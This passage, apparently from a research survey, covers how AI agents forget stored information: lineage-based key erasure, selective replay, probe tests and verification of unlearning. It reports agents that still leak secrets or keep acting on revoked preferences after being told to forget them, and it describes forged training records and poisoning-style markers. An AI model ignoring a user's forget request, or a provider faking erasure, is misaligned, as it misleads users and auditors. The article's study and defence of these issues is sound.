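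2. Every descendant's key comes from an input that includes at least one hidden number, either the missing key or the key of another descendant. Working down the graph, each of these keys therefore looks random to the attacker.
3. The system encrypts each record under its own random-looking key, so an attacker who could learn anything from the encrypted text would have broken the cipher.

Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts at each hash function, the attacker would gain an advantage of less than 1 in 2¹⁵⁵ from guessing. This version of the proof treats the hash functions as perfectly random. A second version needs only assumptions that are more standard, but its bound is looser.

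The cryptography is the strongest part of the system. The assumption that the links are complete is weaker because, as with trust labels, a tool that bypasses the system leaves links out, and whatever the model then writes stays readable after erasure.

The guarantee also assumes that sources are independent. If Alice repeats the code on Wednesday, forgetting Monday's message does not erase the code. A tool can also repeat the code. LinEra counts a tool's output as a source with no parents, so if the agent sends the code to a delivery website and the website's confirmation repeats it, no link shows that the confirmation depends on Alice's message. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) acknowledges that data collectors in general can't track the dependencies that some user behaviour creates. An attacker may also be able to infer a deleted value from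 related records. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) warns that blocking every such inference could require many further deletions.

LinEra doesn't cover the model's weights, the contents of working memory when the request is made, or copies that have already left the system, such as the message to the courier. The lineage graph is unencrypted, so a thief could see that Alice once stored something and how many memories came from it, but not what she stored.

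### The test with planted secrets

In their main test, Ameur and colleagues replayed ten long conversations that totaled 5,953 turns and contained 71 planted secrets. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories. The user then asked the system to forget the turns that contained the secrets, and an attacker obtained every file and the current keys.

The attacker looked for each secret in readable records and in the raw bytes of the files. It also compared readable embeddings with the true sentence and 99 decoys, counting a success if the true sentence matched best, and looked for readable descendants that still mentioned the secret's topic. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered by any of these methods in this test and in the earlier one with a smaller writer.

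| Method of erasure | Smaller writer, 35 secrets | Larger writer, 71 secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 35 | 70 |
| One key per object | 22 | 67 |
| One key per five sessions | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra, attributed rule | 3 | 13 |
| LinEra, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

The "recovered" count includes cases where only the topic survived, so it overstates the attacker's success. With one key per object, the exact secret was readable only in the 60 cases where the writer had copied it. All 67 leaks came from memories the model had written and none from storage residue, so better encryption of individual records would not have helped.

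The proof predicts LinEra's result of zero when the links are complete, and they were complete in this test because the researchers had logged every prompt in full. The test confirms that the software works as designed, but it can't measure how often a real agent would fail to record a link.

### The cost law

The sound rule also erases memories that only shared a context with the forgotten message. In the run with the smaller writer, forgetting one turn erased 58 derived memories on average.

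A simple formula predicts the loss. Suppose users ask the agent to forget a random fraction p of all turns. A memory that traces back to a single turn survives with probability 1 − p. A memory that traces back to f turns survives only if the users keep all f of them, which has probability (1 − p)ᶠ. The expected share of such memories that the system erases is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If p is 1% and the writer sees four turns at a time, this gives 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. With four-turn windows, Ameur and colleagues measured 3.9% for the smaller writer and 3.8% for the larger one.

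Session summaries do far worse. The larger writer read a whole session at a time, along with earlier summaries that the search returned, so each of its memories traced back to 181.5 turns on average. Forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of its memories.

Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high. The formula has to be applied to each memory and the results averaged, because the predicted loss levels off towards 100% as f grows. Suppose half the memories trace back to 10 turns each and half to 353, which also averages 181.5. The formula predicts the loss of 9.6% of the first half and 97.1% of the second, or 53% overall. When Ameur and colleagues averaged over the real distribution, the formula predicted 77.2%. The remaining gap may be due to chance, since they measured only three random selections of turns and many memories share the same ancestors.

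The same averaging applies to trust labels. If 1% of turns contained outside text, the sound rule would label about 75% of the smaller writer's memories as untrusted. Calculating from their average number of ancestors would overestimate this share at 81%.

### Smaller windows and rebuilt memories

Developers can control how much the memory writer reads, though not how much users want to forget. Ameur and colleagues varied how much the smaller writer read in two of the conversations. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

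| What the writer reads | Average source turns per memory | Erased when users forget 1% | Erased when users forget 10% | Answer score with nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| Whole session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

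Short windows gave better answers even before the agent had to forget anything, probably because a small model leaves out more when it summarises a long session. The larger writer also scored higher with four-turn windows (31.8) than with whole sessions (27.8). But a writer given only four turns at a time can't write a memory connecting remarks made weeks apart, and these questions may not measure how much a user would miss such memories.

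Short windows also lead the writer to copy secrets word for word more often. With two-turn windows and one key per object, the attacker recovered all 11 secrets in those conversations, compared with seven when the writer read whole sessions. Shortening the window to get better answers, without tracking lineage, therefore makes deletion less effective.

The other remedy is re-derivation, in which the same model responds to a forget request by rewriting each affected summary from the surviving turns and memories. The new memories derive only from surviving material, so the guarantee still holds. The table shows the larger writer's answer scores only on questions whose evidence nobody had asked the agent to forget.

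| Writer | Nothing forgotten | 1% forgotten | 1%, after re-derivation | 10% forgotten | 10%, after re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four-turn windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Re-derivation restored the scores almost completely. After 1% of turns were removed, re-deriving whole sessions required the model to rewrite 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn windows, it had to rewrite only 57 short passages.

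Keeping the raw messages searchable helps too. With the smaller writer, forgetting 1% of turns cut the share of searches that found the right session from 63.2% to 18.9% when the agent could search only derived memories. When it could also search the surviving messages, the share fell from 79.5% to 70.2%.

### Mem0 with and without LinEra

Ameur and colleagues also tried LinEra on Mem0. They sent it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and Mem0 wrote 11 memories. To erase the secrets in the ordinary way, they searched for memories on each topic and called Mem0's delete function on every match. This removed three memories, and none of the remaining ones mentioned a secret. But all three secrets were still in the files, because Mem0's delete function writes the old text of each deleted memory into a history table.

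Connecting LinEra to Mem0 took about 140 lines of code, and the researchers had to keep the history table out of permanent storage. After LinEra erased the two messages and their descendants, the attacker found no secrets, but only one of the 11 memories survived. In a longer run with 60 messages and a larger model, ordinary deletion left six secrets in the history table, while LinEra left none and three of 130 memories survived.

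The losses were this heavy because the model that writes Mem0's memories is given the last ten messages and the most similar existing memories each time. If one memory derives from a message that must be forgotten, so do later memories written with that memory in the context. A developer who wants Mem0 to forget reliably would have to give the model less context or be ready to rebuild almost the whole store after an erasure request.

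## Can a memory's influence on later behaviour be undone?

An operator can undo a memory's influence on the agent itself by restoring the agent's state from just before it read the information and rerunning every later step without that information. In tests on short sessions, this worked as well as starting over and took much less work. Rerunning the steps can't take back anything that has already left the agent, such as a message to a courier, so the operator can at best compensate for those effects.

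Erasing stored descendants removes what the agent wrote down, but a running session can also hold the information in its context, KV cache and planned actions. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, call all of this the agent's execution state, and they call removing information from it execution-state unlearning.

### The counterfactual standard

Yao and colleagues use a counterfactual standard for forgetting. An agent has forgotten something only if it behaves as it would have if it had received the same inputs without that information. Alice's assistant fails if it still gives couriers the door code she asked it to forget. It also fails if it refuses to discuss doors or has lost its notes about her deliveries, because an assistant that had never received the code would still have those notes and would ask her for the code.

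Saleh and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with agents that never received the secret. Xie and colleagues' BEMULA control lacks only the forget request, so it can show whether the request had an effect but not whether the agent behaves as though it had never known the fact.

To make the standard precise, Yao and colleagues treat a session as a sequence of states:

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Rₜ is the agent's state after step t, oₜ is the input it receives at that step (such as a message or a tool result), and F stands for the model and its surrounding software. The session has T steps, and the unwanted information first arrives at step τ. The twin receives the same inputs, except that step τ lacks the unwanted information. Exact forgetting means replacing the agent's final state with the twin's.

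### Why exact forgetting takes T − τ + 1 steps

Suppose a session has 100 steps and Alice's door code arrives at step 90, so T = 100 and τ = 90.

The operator can reuse the real session's states up to step 89. The agent and its twin start in the same state and receive the same inputs through step 89, so their states match after each of those steps.

Every state from step 90 onwards is suspect, because step 90 reads the code, step 91 reads the state that step 90 produced, and so on to step 100. Some of these steps may not have used the code, but a record of what each step read can't prove that they didn't. The sound rule for recording a memory's parents rests on the same reasoning.

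The operator therefore starts from the state after step 89 and has to run F to get each of the twin's later states. Each run advances the session by one step, so reaching step 100 takes

T − τ + 1 = 100 − 90 + 1 = 11 runs

Restarting the session would take 100. Any exact method that can only read stored records and run F needs at least 11 in the worst case.

Yao and colleagues' method, selective replay, follows the lineage graph to find the step where the information entered. It then restores the last clean state, removes the information from the recorded inputs and runs the remaining steps again. Restoring the KV cache is easy because the cached values for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the information entered at step 90, the program cuts the cache off before that step.

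Replay saves more computation the sooner the request follows the information. In one set of tests, replay recomputed 162 tokens when the information arrived in the last turn and 1,218 when it arrived in the first, compared with 1,330 for a full reset. For an agent with persistent memory, each session could count as one step. If Alice mentioned her code in March and in June asked the agent to forget it, replay would mean rerunning three months of sessions. Rebuilding only the affected memories is more practical over that long a period, although it doesn't redo the agent's decisions.

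A different model architecture might avoid some of this work. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes one in which deleting a block of text leaves exactly the memory the model would have had without it, with no recomputation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a long context, deleting a block and generating text took about an eighth of a second, compared with 14–30 seconds when a standard model had to recompute its cache. An operator would still have to deal with whatever the agent wrote after reading the block.

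### Tests on 280 sessions

Yao and colleagues built 280 sessions from three existing benchmarks. The unwanted item, such as a home address or an account identifier, reached the agent from its memory or in a tool result. The agent, running Llama 3.1 8B, then used the item in answers, summaries or plans. After a request to forget the item, the agent received a new task, such as booking an appointment near the user's home. The researchers counted a leak if the item appeared in the answer, a tool call or a new memory.

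They also measured how far the agent's tool use differed from the twin's, where zero means no difference. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| What the operator does | Leaks on the new task | Leaks under any of six probes | Difference from twin's actions | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Deletes the stored record | 86–100% | – | 0.37 | 36 |
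| Tells the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Removes the original text but keeps later notes | 39–94% | 73–97% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Removes the original and its descendants | 0% | – | 0.22 | 36 |
| Redacts the item's wording and rebuilds the session | 0% | – | 0.39 | 220 |
| Full reset without the item | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Full reset that reuses the clean part of the cache | 0% | – | 0 | 202 |
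| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the stored record made no difference, but the researchers left the running session alone, so the item was still in its context. The result shows that deleting a record doesn't affect a session already under way, but not what a fresh session would know. The leaks still mattered, because in ToolSandbox, one of the three benchmarks, 98% of them were in the parts of tool calls that determine where an action is directed.

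Deleting a memory can change an agent's behaviour when the knowledge exists only in its memory files. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a world of blocks for 30 hours and kept notes. Researchers then erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files. In later runs, the agent built an average of two towers, down from six, and its scores on three other goals didn't change.

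Removing only the original text failed in most cases because the agent's own notes repeated or paraphrased it. Removing its descendants as well stopped the leaks, but the agent then lacked summaries and plans that its twin would have had. Removing only the item's own entries from the KV cache was more precise but worked worse. The item still leaked in 13–93% of sessions because the model had computed the later entries with the item in context, and the agent's actions differed more from the twin's (0.47) than with no removal (0.38).

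Comparing selective replay's 133 tokens with 1,235 overstates its advantage. A reset that reuses the clean part of the cache is a sensible alternative and needed 202 tokens, so selective replay used about a third fewer. Even that saving depended on knowing which later turns were independent of the item. Half of them were, and the test supplied this information. With no independent turns, the two approaches needed the same number of tokens.

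These sessions are also very short, given that agents may run for weeks, and the models are small. The main findings held on two other models with about 7 billion parameters each.

### Asking in more than one way

Telling the agent to forget an item looked fairly effective in tests with a single task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the leak rate was zero, but only because the task never required the item.

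Yao and colleagues therefore tried to elicit the item with several kinds of prompt, much like BEMULA's extraction questions. Their six probes included the original task, a direct question, a request to list what the agent knew and a sentence for it to complete. In all 30 sessions from each benchmark, at least one probe recovered the item from agents that had been told to forget it. Asking the agents what they had been told to forget was alone sufficient to recover it in 87–100% of cases.

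The researchers also ran every probe on the twin and dropped any that produced false alarms. They rejected a language model as a judge because it reported leaks in 34% of cases where the agent had never seen the item.

Faulty scoring can also hide a leak. In one test, Saleh and colleagues' original scoring program counted no successful recoveries by Mistral, although 77 of the model's 104 replies contained the deleted secret. The program missed the secret because it was in a different field from the one the program read.

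A probe can put the information back into the agent's memory. When Saleh and colleagues let the agent save a secret it had just recovered, Qwen repeated the secret in a fresh session in all 76 cases, compared with 64 when the agent did not save it again. The other two models showed no consistent effect. An auditor should therefore run probes on a copy of the agent or block it from saving what it says during the test.

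Information-flow control doesn't solve this problem either. Yao and colleagues tried a defence modelled on FIDES. It kept the item out of restricted parts of tool calls, but the item still appeared in free text in 92–100% of cases. Adding replay reduced this rate to zero.

### A preference the agent never mentions

Searching an agent's replies for the words of a deleted memory can't detect a preference that affects the agent's choices without appearing in those replies. Suppose Alice told her assistant never to use a certain courier company and later asked it to forget that. The assistant might never mention the rule again but still avoid the company every time.

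Yao and colleagues tested this with 30 such preferences. After the user revoked each one, the agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers, one of which the old preference excluded. It made each choice twice, with the order of the providers reversed the second time. The table shows how often it avoided the excluded provider.

| What the operator did | Avoided the provider | Mentioned the revoked reason |
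|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Deleted the stored record | 100% | 0% |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Redacted the wording and rebuilt the session | 100% | 0% |
| Removed the original text but kept later notes | 80% | 0% |
| Full reset, as for an agent that never saw the preference | 32% | 0% |
| Selective replay | 32% | 0% |

All of these methods would have passed a text search. The agents avoided the provider in 80–100% of episodes, which the paper describes as acting on the revoked preference. But an agent that had never seen the preference also avoided the provider 32% of the time, so the preference accounts for 48–68 percentage points, which is still a very large effect.

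Redaction worked much better when the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words. The agent then avoided the provider 35% of the time, close to the twin's 32%. When the researchers removed the original text but kept the notes, the agent still avoided the provider 80% of the time. Redaction can remove an influence if the operator knows exactly which words to look for and searches every note, as the researchers did in the block world. Preferences are hard to remove this way because the model often restates them in its own words.

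### Does every later step need redoing?

Replay reruns every step after the information arrived because there is no proof that any of them was unaffected by it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how many later conclusions actually become wrong when someone corrects a source fact.

In each of 50 simulated histories, an assistant received 24 facts about suppliers, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions from them by fixed logical rules. In the runs with a DeepSeek model, 2,630 conclusions depended directly or indirectly on a corrected fact, counting a conclusion once for each such fact. Only 682 of these, or 26%, were wrong after the correction.

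For example, Alice's assistant might conclude that a parcel can be delivered because either the porter is in or the courier has the door code. If it learns that the porter is away, the conclusion still holds as long as the courier has the code.

Chae and colleagues had a model link each conclusion only to the memories that supported it. For the longest chains of reasoning, these links covered about half of the full lineage, yet following them reached 95–100% of the wrong conclusions. The same number of random links, with the same overall accuracy, reached only 66–68%. The selected links worked because they nearly always included a certificate, a set of facts that guarantee the conclusion by themselves. As long as those facts stay the same, changes to other facts can't make the conclusion wrong.

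This could greatly reduce the work of repairing the damage from a false memory. It doesn't help with secrecy, because a conclusion can remain correct and still reveal the deleted fact. For example, a note that the courier can enter with code 74200 is still true after Alice asks her assistant to forget the code. The reduction in work also depends on conclusions having more support than they need. On a public benchmark where every link in a chain of lookups was necessary, nearly everything derived from a corrected fact needed repair.

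### The assumptions behind exact replay

The proof treats the agent as deterministic, but models normally choose among likely next words at random. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that rounding differences on graphics processors can change the output even with this randomness turned off. This matters little for forgetting, since a replay that turns out differently is still something the twin could have done. When Yao and colleagues fixed the random choices, replay matched a full reset token for token in all 450 comparisons, as the proof predicts. When they let the choices vary, they detected no difference in tool use or wording, though they caution that this doesn't prove there was none.

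Replay also needs tool results that would have been the same if the agent had never had the information. The operator can reuse the recorded results or rerun the tools on a saved copy of their environment. Without a saved copy, a mailbox or price list may have changed since the original run. Recorded results may also be unsuitable, because some, such as a delivery website's confirmation of Alice's code, exist only because the agent had the code.

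Existing software for restoring agents can undo only part of a memory's influence. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems. Depending on the system, a checkpoint covers the agent's conversation and progress, its project files or its whole virtual machine. Restoring it leaves outside services unchanged. Some systems restore these parts separately, so an agent could return to files from before a malware clean-up while keeping a later record that the files had passed a scan.

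Human replies are harder to replay than tool results. Suppose the assistant asked "Shall I send the courier your usual code?" and Alice answered "Yes". The twin would have asked her what the code was, and her recorded "Yes" doesn't answer that question. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover replies that would have been different. An operator could stop the replay at the first such reply and ask Alice to continue from there, but she would have to repeat the rest of the conversation.

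The last assumption is that the agent has done nothing irreversible outside its own system since step τ. Selective replay simulates consequential tool calls so that the agent doesn't repeat them, but ordinary restore functions may not do this. When Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point before a payment, it paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, it never paid twice. The simulated bank's check for duplicates failed because the model generated a new reference number each time. The researchers also found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

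### When other records give the secret away

Even after a perfect replay, the agent may be able to work out a deleted secret from other records. A twin that never stored the secret could do the same, so the agent still meets the counterfactual standard.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations. For each secret, they wrote ordinary messages that never stated it but implied it when combined. For example, a contract might name a company, a filing might name the company's owner, and a record of a dinner might name the owner's spouse.

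After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, the assistants' accuracy fell by 12–50 percentage points when they searched for the evidence themselves. But the same models still identified 85–99% of the secrets when the researchers gave them all the surviving evidence directly. An assistant may therefore fail to answer a question even though it still stores all the information needed to answer it.

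On average, deleting three well-chosen messages would have broken every route to a secret. But when a model chose ten further messages to delete from 20 search results, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable, partly because the search often missed the messages that mattered. These results show that a user who wants a secret to be unrecoverable is asking for more than the counterfactual standard requires. However, Zhang and colleagues gave every secret a trail of evidence by design, so the figures don't measure how often real secrets have one.

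### What replay can't take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what it believes and what it has changed in the world. Replay can restore the beliefs. Whether anyone can reverse the changes depends on the kind of action, for which Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

- No effect: the agent only read something, such as a calendar.
- Restorable: the agent can put back the exact earlier state, such as a private file it saved before editing.
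- Compensable: a known further action, at a limited cost, leads to a result that the user accepts as equivalent.
- Hard to recover: recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work.
- Irreversible: the agent disclosed information, destroyed the only copy of something or caused another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for.

An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the full earlier state, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it.

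Waghmare and Sufi drafted classifications for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they classified 115 (57%) as irreversible. These ratings are uncertain and may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe.

The table applies this distinction between reversal and compensation to effects that an agent's memory might cause.

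| Effect | Possible compensation | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A message sent to a courier | A correction, a request to delete it or a new door code | Whatever the courier read or copied |
| A purchase | Cancellation, return or refund | Fees, lost time and the seller's records |
| Code merged into a shared project | A new change that reverses it | Released copies and later work that relies on it |
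| An entry in another agent's memory | A forget request to that agent's operator | Anything the operator can't trace or won't delete |
| A procedure refined through use | Withdrawing it and relearning from unaffected tasks | The results of tasks already done with it |

Sometimes the best remedy for a disclosure is to make the information useless. If the assistant sent Alice's door code to the wrong person, she can change the code, just as people can replace passwords and payment cards. A medical diagnosis can't be replaced, so an agent should need stronger permission to send one.

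### The limits of compensating actions

Undoing a change can destroy work that other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A merge kept the edit if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged and deferred the repair.

Undoing changes to shared code carries a similar risk. When a colleague had added a commit (a saved set of changes) after the agent's, a command to step back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. An operator therefore has to reverse the agent's own commit rather than the latest one.

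An older method for handling long-running transactions, called a saga, divides each transaction into smaller steps and pairs every step with an action that reverses its effects. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares these actions when it plans an agent's work, and the STRATUS system keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM's reliance on prompts because a language model may choose the wrong reversing action or give it the wrong details. Developers can reduce this risk by specifying the reversing action for each tool in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires this, and also requires explicit permission for actions that cannot be reversed. It warns that when several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's work may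 require coordination with the others.

The operator has to know whether an action happened before compensating for it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a remote service doesn't prove that the action failed. An order may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. The operator should check with the seller before placing the order again or assuming there is nothing to cancel.

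Information in other agents' memories is hard to trace because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, communication can carry it to agents with different owners. Alice's operator can't roll back the courier company's agent, whatever the law requires of either company. A record of what her assistant sent, and to whom, at least shows where to direct a request.

### Procedures that keep changing

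A refined procedure remains inside the agent, so replay could in theory rebuild it, but the agent may have refined it over many tasks whose real results nobody can reproduce. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a cleaning skill guides the agent to clean an object before putting it away, and the record of that task is then used to revise the skill.

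The procedure may have stopped containing the original information long before anyone asks the agent to forget it. If a false memory once led Alice's assistant to skip an identity check and the delivery went well, the assistant could learn to skip the check without keeping the false memory. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) similarly points out that an agent may still repeat a course of action after its model has been stopped from stating particular knowledge. The paper's goal is to make agents forget that course of action but still be able to complete the task.

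Testing an agent only once, right after the repair, may miss deleted behaviour that returns later. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) studies networks of agents that continue to learn. It uses a counterfactual network as the ideal and measures how much of the deleted behaviour remains immediately after deletion and how much returns in later rounds of learning.

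## Can anyone verify that erasure happened?

An auditor can verify some parts of an erasure, but nobody can prove to a remote user that no copy exists. Suppose Alice's assistant reports that it has erased her door code. This could mean that nobody can read the code in the assistant's memory store, that the assistant behaves as though it had never received the code, or that no copy exists anywhere. One of these can be true while another is false. The assistant may behave as though it had never received the code while last night's backup still contains it. The code may also be gone from the store but remain in a model that the provider has already trained on her chats.

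### Receipts, keys and tests

The simplest evidence is a deletion receipt, a signed statement of which records the operator deleted and when. Ameur and colleagues mention ForgetAgent, a system that deletes records across several layers of an agent's memory and then issues such receipts. As with a signed memory, the signature proves only who made the statement, but Alice could hold the company to it if her code later turned up in a leak. A badly designed receipt could reveal the secret. If it identified the record by a hash of "74200", anyone could hash all 100,000 five-digit numbers and look for a match, so a random record number is safer.

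An append-only log like MemLineage's shows that nobody has changed its entries, but not that the operator logged every copy. An auditor with access to the system can also compare the whole memory store before and after the erasure request. Ding and colleagues propose an evaluation that scores agents on changes to their stored state as well as on their answers. Their pilot found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information the evaluation requires.

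Destroying a key gives better evidence that the store is unreadable. An auditor can take all the files and the current keys, as the attacker did in the tests of LinEra, and check that the forgotten records no longer decrypt. But the auditor sees only the keys that the operator hands over, and an operator who saved a copy of an old key before destroying it can still decrypt the records.

Trusted hardware reduces this risk. A sealed chip can create the key, never release it, and sign a statement that it has destroyed the key. Alice then has to trust the chip's maker and the program running on the chip instead of the operator's word about the key. The chip has no control over text that the operator decrypted earlier and saved elsewhere.

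Behavioural tests are the only check that a user can run without the operator's help. They can expose a failure but can't rule one out. If 300 independent attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to the kinds of question tested. An agent may also still have the code but decline to reveal it, so Yao and colleagues needed six probes to catch agents that had seemed to forget.

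### Why a remote operator can't prove that it kept no copy

If an honest operator can always pass a test over the internet by deleting Alice's code and then answering questions, a dishonest operator can pass it too. The dishonest operator could first copy the code to a disk that takes no part in the test, then delete the original and run the same program as the honest operator. Both would give the same answers. Better questions wouldn't help, because the operator never needs the spare disk to answer them.

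Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, found an exception for small devices, such as sensors, whose total memory is known. Their proof of secure erasure works as follows:

1. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of all the device's writable memory.
2. The device writes these bits over everything it has stored.
3. Once it has received the last bit, the device sends all n bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

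Random bits can't be compressed. If the device kept k bits of old data, it would have room for only n − k bits, enough to tell apart 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible messages, so it would return the right message with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. A five-digit code takes up 17 bits, so a device that kept Alice's code would have at most about a 1 in 131,000 chance of passing.

This holds however powerful the device's processor is, provided that nobody has altered the hardware and the device gets no outside help during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that a device can easily defeat such protocols if another machine does the work for it. Their own protocols allow an outside helper if communication with it is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) adds that isolation is hard to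 enforce over a wireless connection, which limits the method to rather specific uses.

The method would suit the electronic lock on Alice's door better than the assistant that stores its code, because a cloud service meets none of these conditions. Outsiders don't know how much storage the service has, its machines are connected to many others, and filling them all with random data would erase every other customer's memories.

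### Exact and approximate unlearning

If the provider has trained a model on Alice's chats, removing her data from the weights requires machine unlearning, which comes in two forms.

Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch without the unwanted data. SISA, a version that needs less compute, divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. The provider has to retrain only the model whose part contained the unwanted data. Even this can take too much compute for large models.

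Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model resembles a retrained one. To say how close the resemblance must be, let U be the model after unlearning and R a model retrained without the data. Both are random, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. The two are ε-indistinguishable if, for every set T of possible models,

P(U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) and P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ T)

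When ε is 0, unlearning and retraining produce every outcome with the same probability, which is the counterfactual standard applied to weights. When ε is 0.1, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025), methods with formal guarantees often use a looser version called (ε, δ)-unlearning. It adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of each inequality.

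A user can't check this condition by looking at a model, because it concerns the probabilities of all the models that training might have produced, and the user sees at most one of them.

### Forged training records

A provider could instead publish a record of the retraining, with the weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next step. In the usual training method,

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

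where η is the step size and the gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A verifier repeats each step and checks that the result matches the next recorded weights. The check has to tolerate small differences, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a dishonest provider could exploit this. Each step depends only on an average over its batch, so two different batches can produce almost the same step. The provider keeps its old model and replaces every batch in the old record that contained Alice's data with a similar one that didn't. The record now fits a model that was never trained on her data, even though the weights haven't changed.

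They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step they drew many random batches and kept the one that came closest to the original result. With batches of 1,000 images, the mismatch was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when they drew from only a sixtieth of the images. They concluded that neither the finished model nor its training record can prove unlearning, and that an auditor has to examine the process itself.

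Later work suggests that forgery is harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect current forgeries because their gradients don't match closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis of how many data points could stand in for others. Thudi and colleagues' proof that forgeries exist also relies on batches growing without limit, so it doesn't show how well a provider could forge with batches of ordinary size.

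### A test with planted markers

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that needs no training record. Before handing over their data, users add a secret marker to some of it, such as four particular words in a news article, and give every marked example the same chosen label. A model trained on this data learns to give that label whenever the marker appears. This works like a poisoning trigger, but here the data's owner uses it to check the provider. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model new examples with the marker and counts how often it gives the chosen label.

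Suppose the label comes back 10% of the time by chance if the provider deleted the data, and 80% of the time if it didn't. With five questions, the probabilities are:

| Times the chosen label comes back | If the data was deleted | If the data was kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% |

If the user accuses the provider whenever the label comes back at least three times, the chance of accusing an honest provider is the sum of the last three figures in the middle column, about 0.9%. The chance of missing a dishonest one is the sum of the first three figures in the right-hand column, about 5.8%. With ten questions and a threshold of five, the two chances fall to 0.16% and 0.64% respectively.

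In the experiments, 5% of users marked half of their data and asked 30 questions each. On news articles, the marker worked 95.6% of the time for data the provider had kept and 26.5% for data it had deleted. With the risk of a false accusation set at 0.1%, the calculated chance of missing a dishonest provider was less than one in a hundred billion. Trying to remove the markers helped the provider, raising the chance of a miss on handwritten characters to about one in 20,000. These calculations use average success rates and treat the questions as independent, so the risk of error for a particular user could be much higher.

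*Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the test can verify erasure only for examples that the user marked before training, so Alice couldn't use it for a code she once mentioned in passing. She would also need enough marked data to affect the model, and a way to query it without the provider knowing who she was. Sommer and colleagues state that the test covers one particular model and not the provider's other storage.

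### Retraining dishonestly

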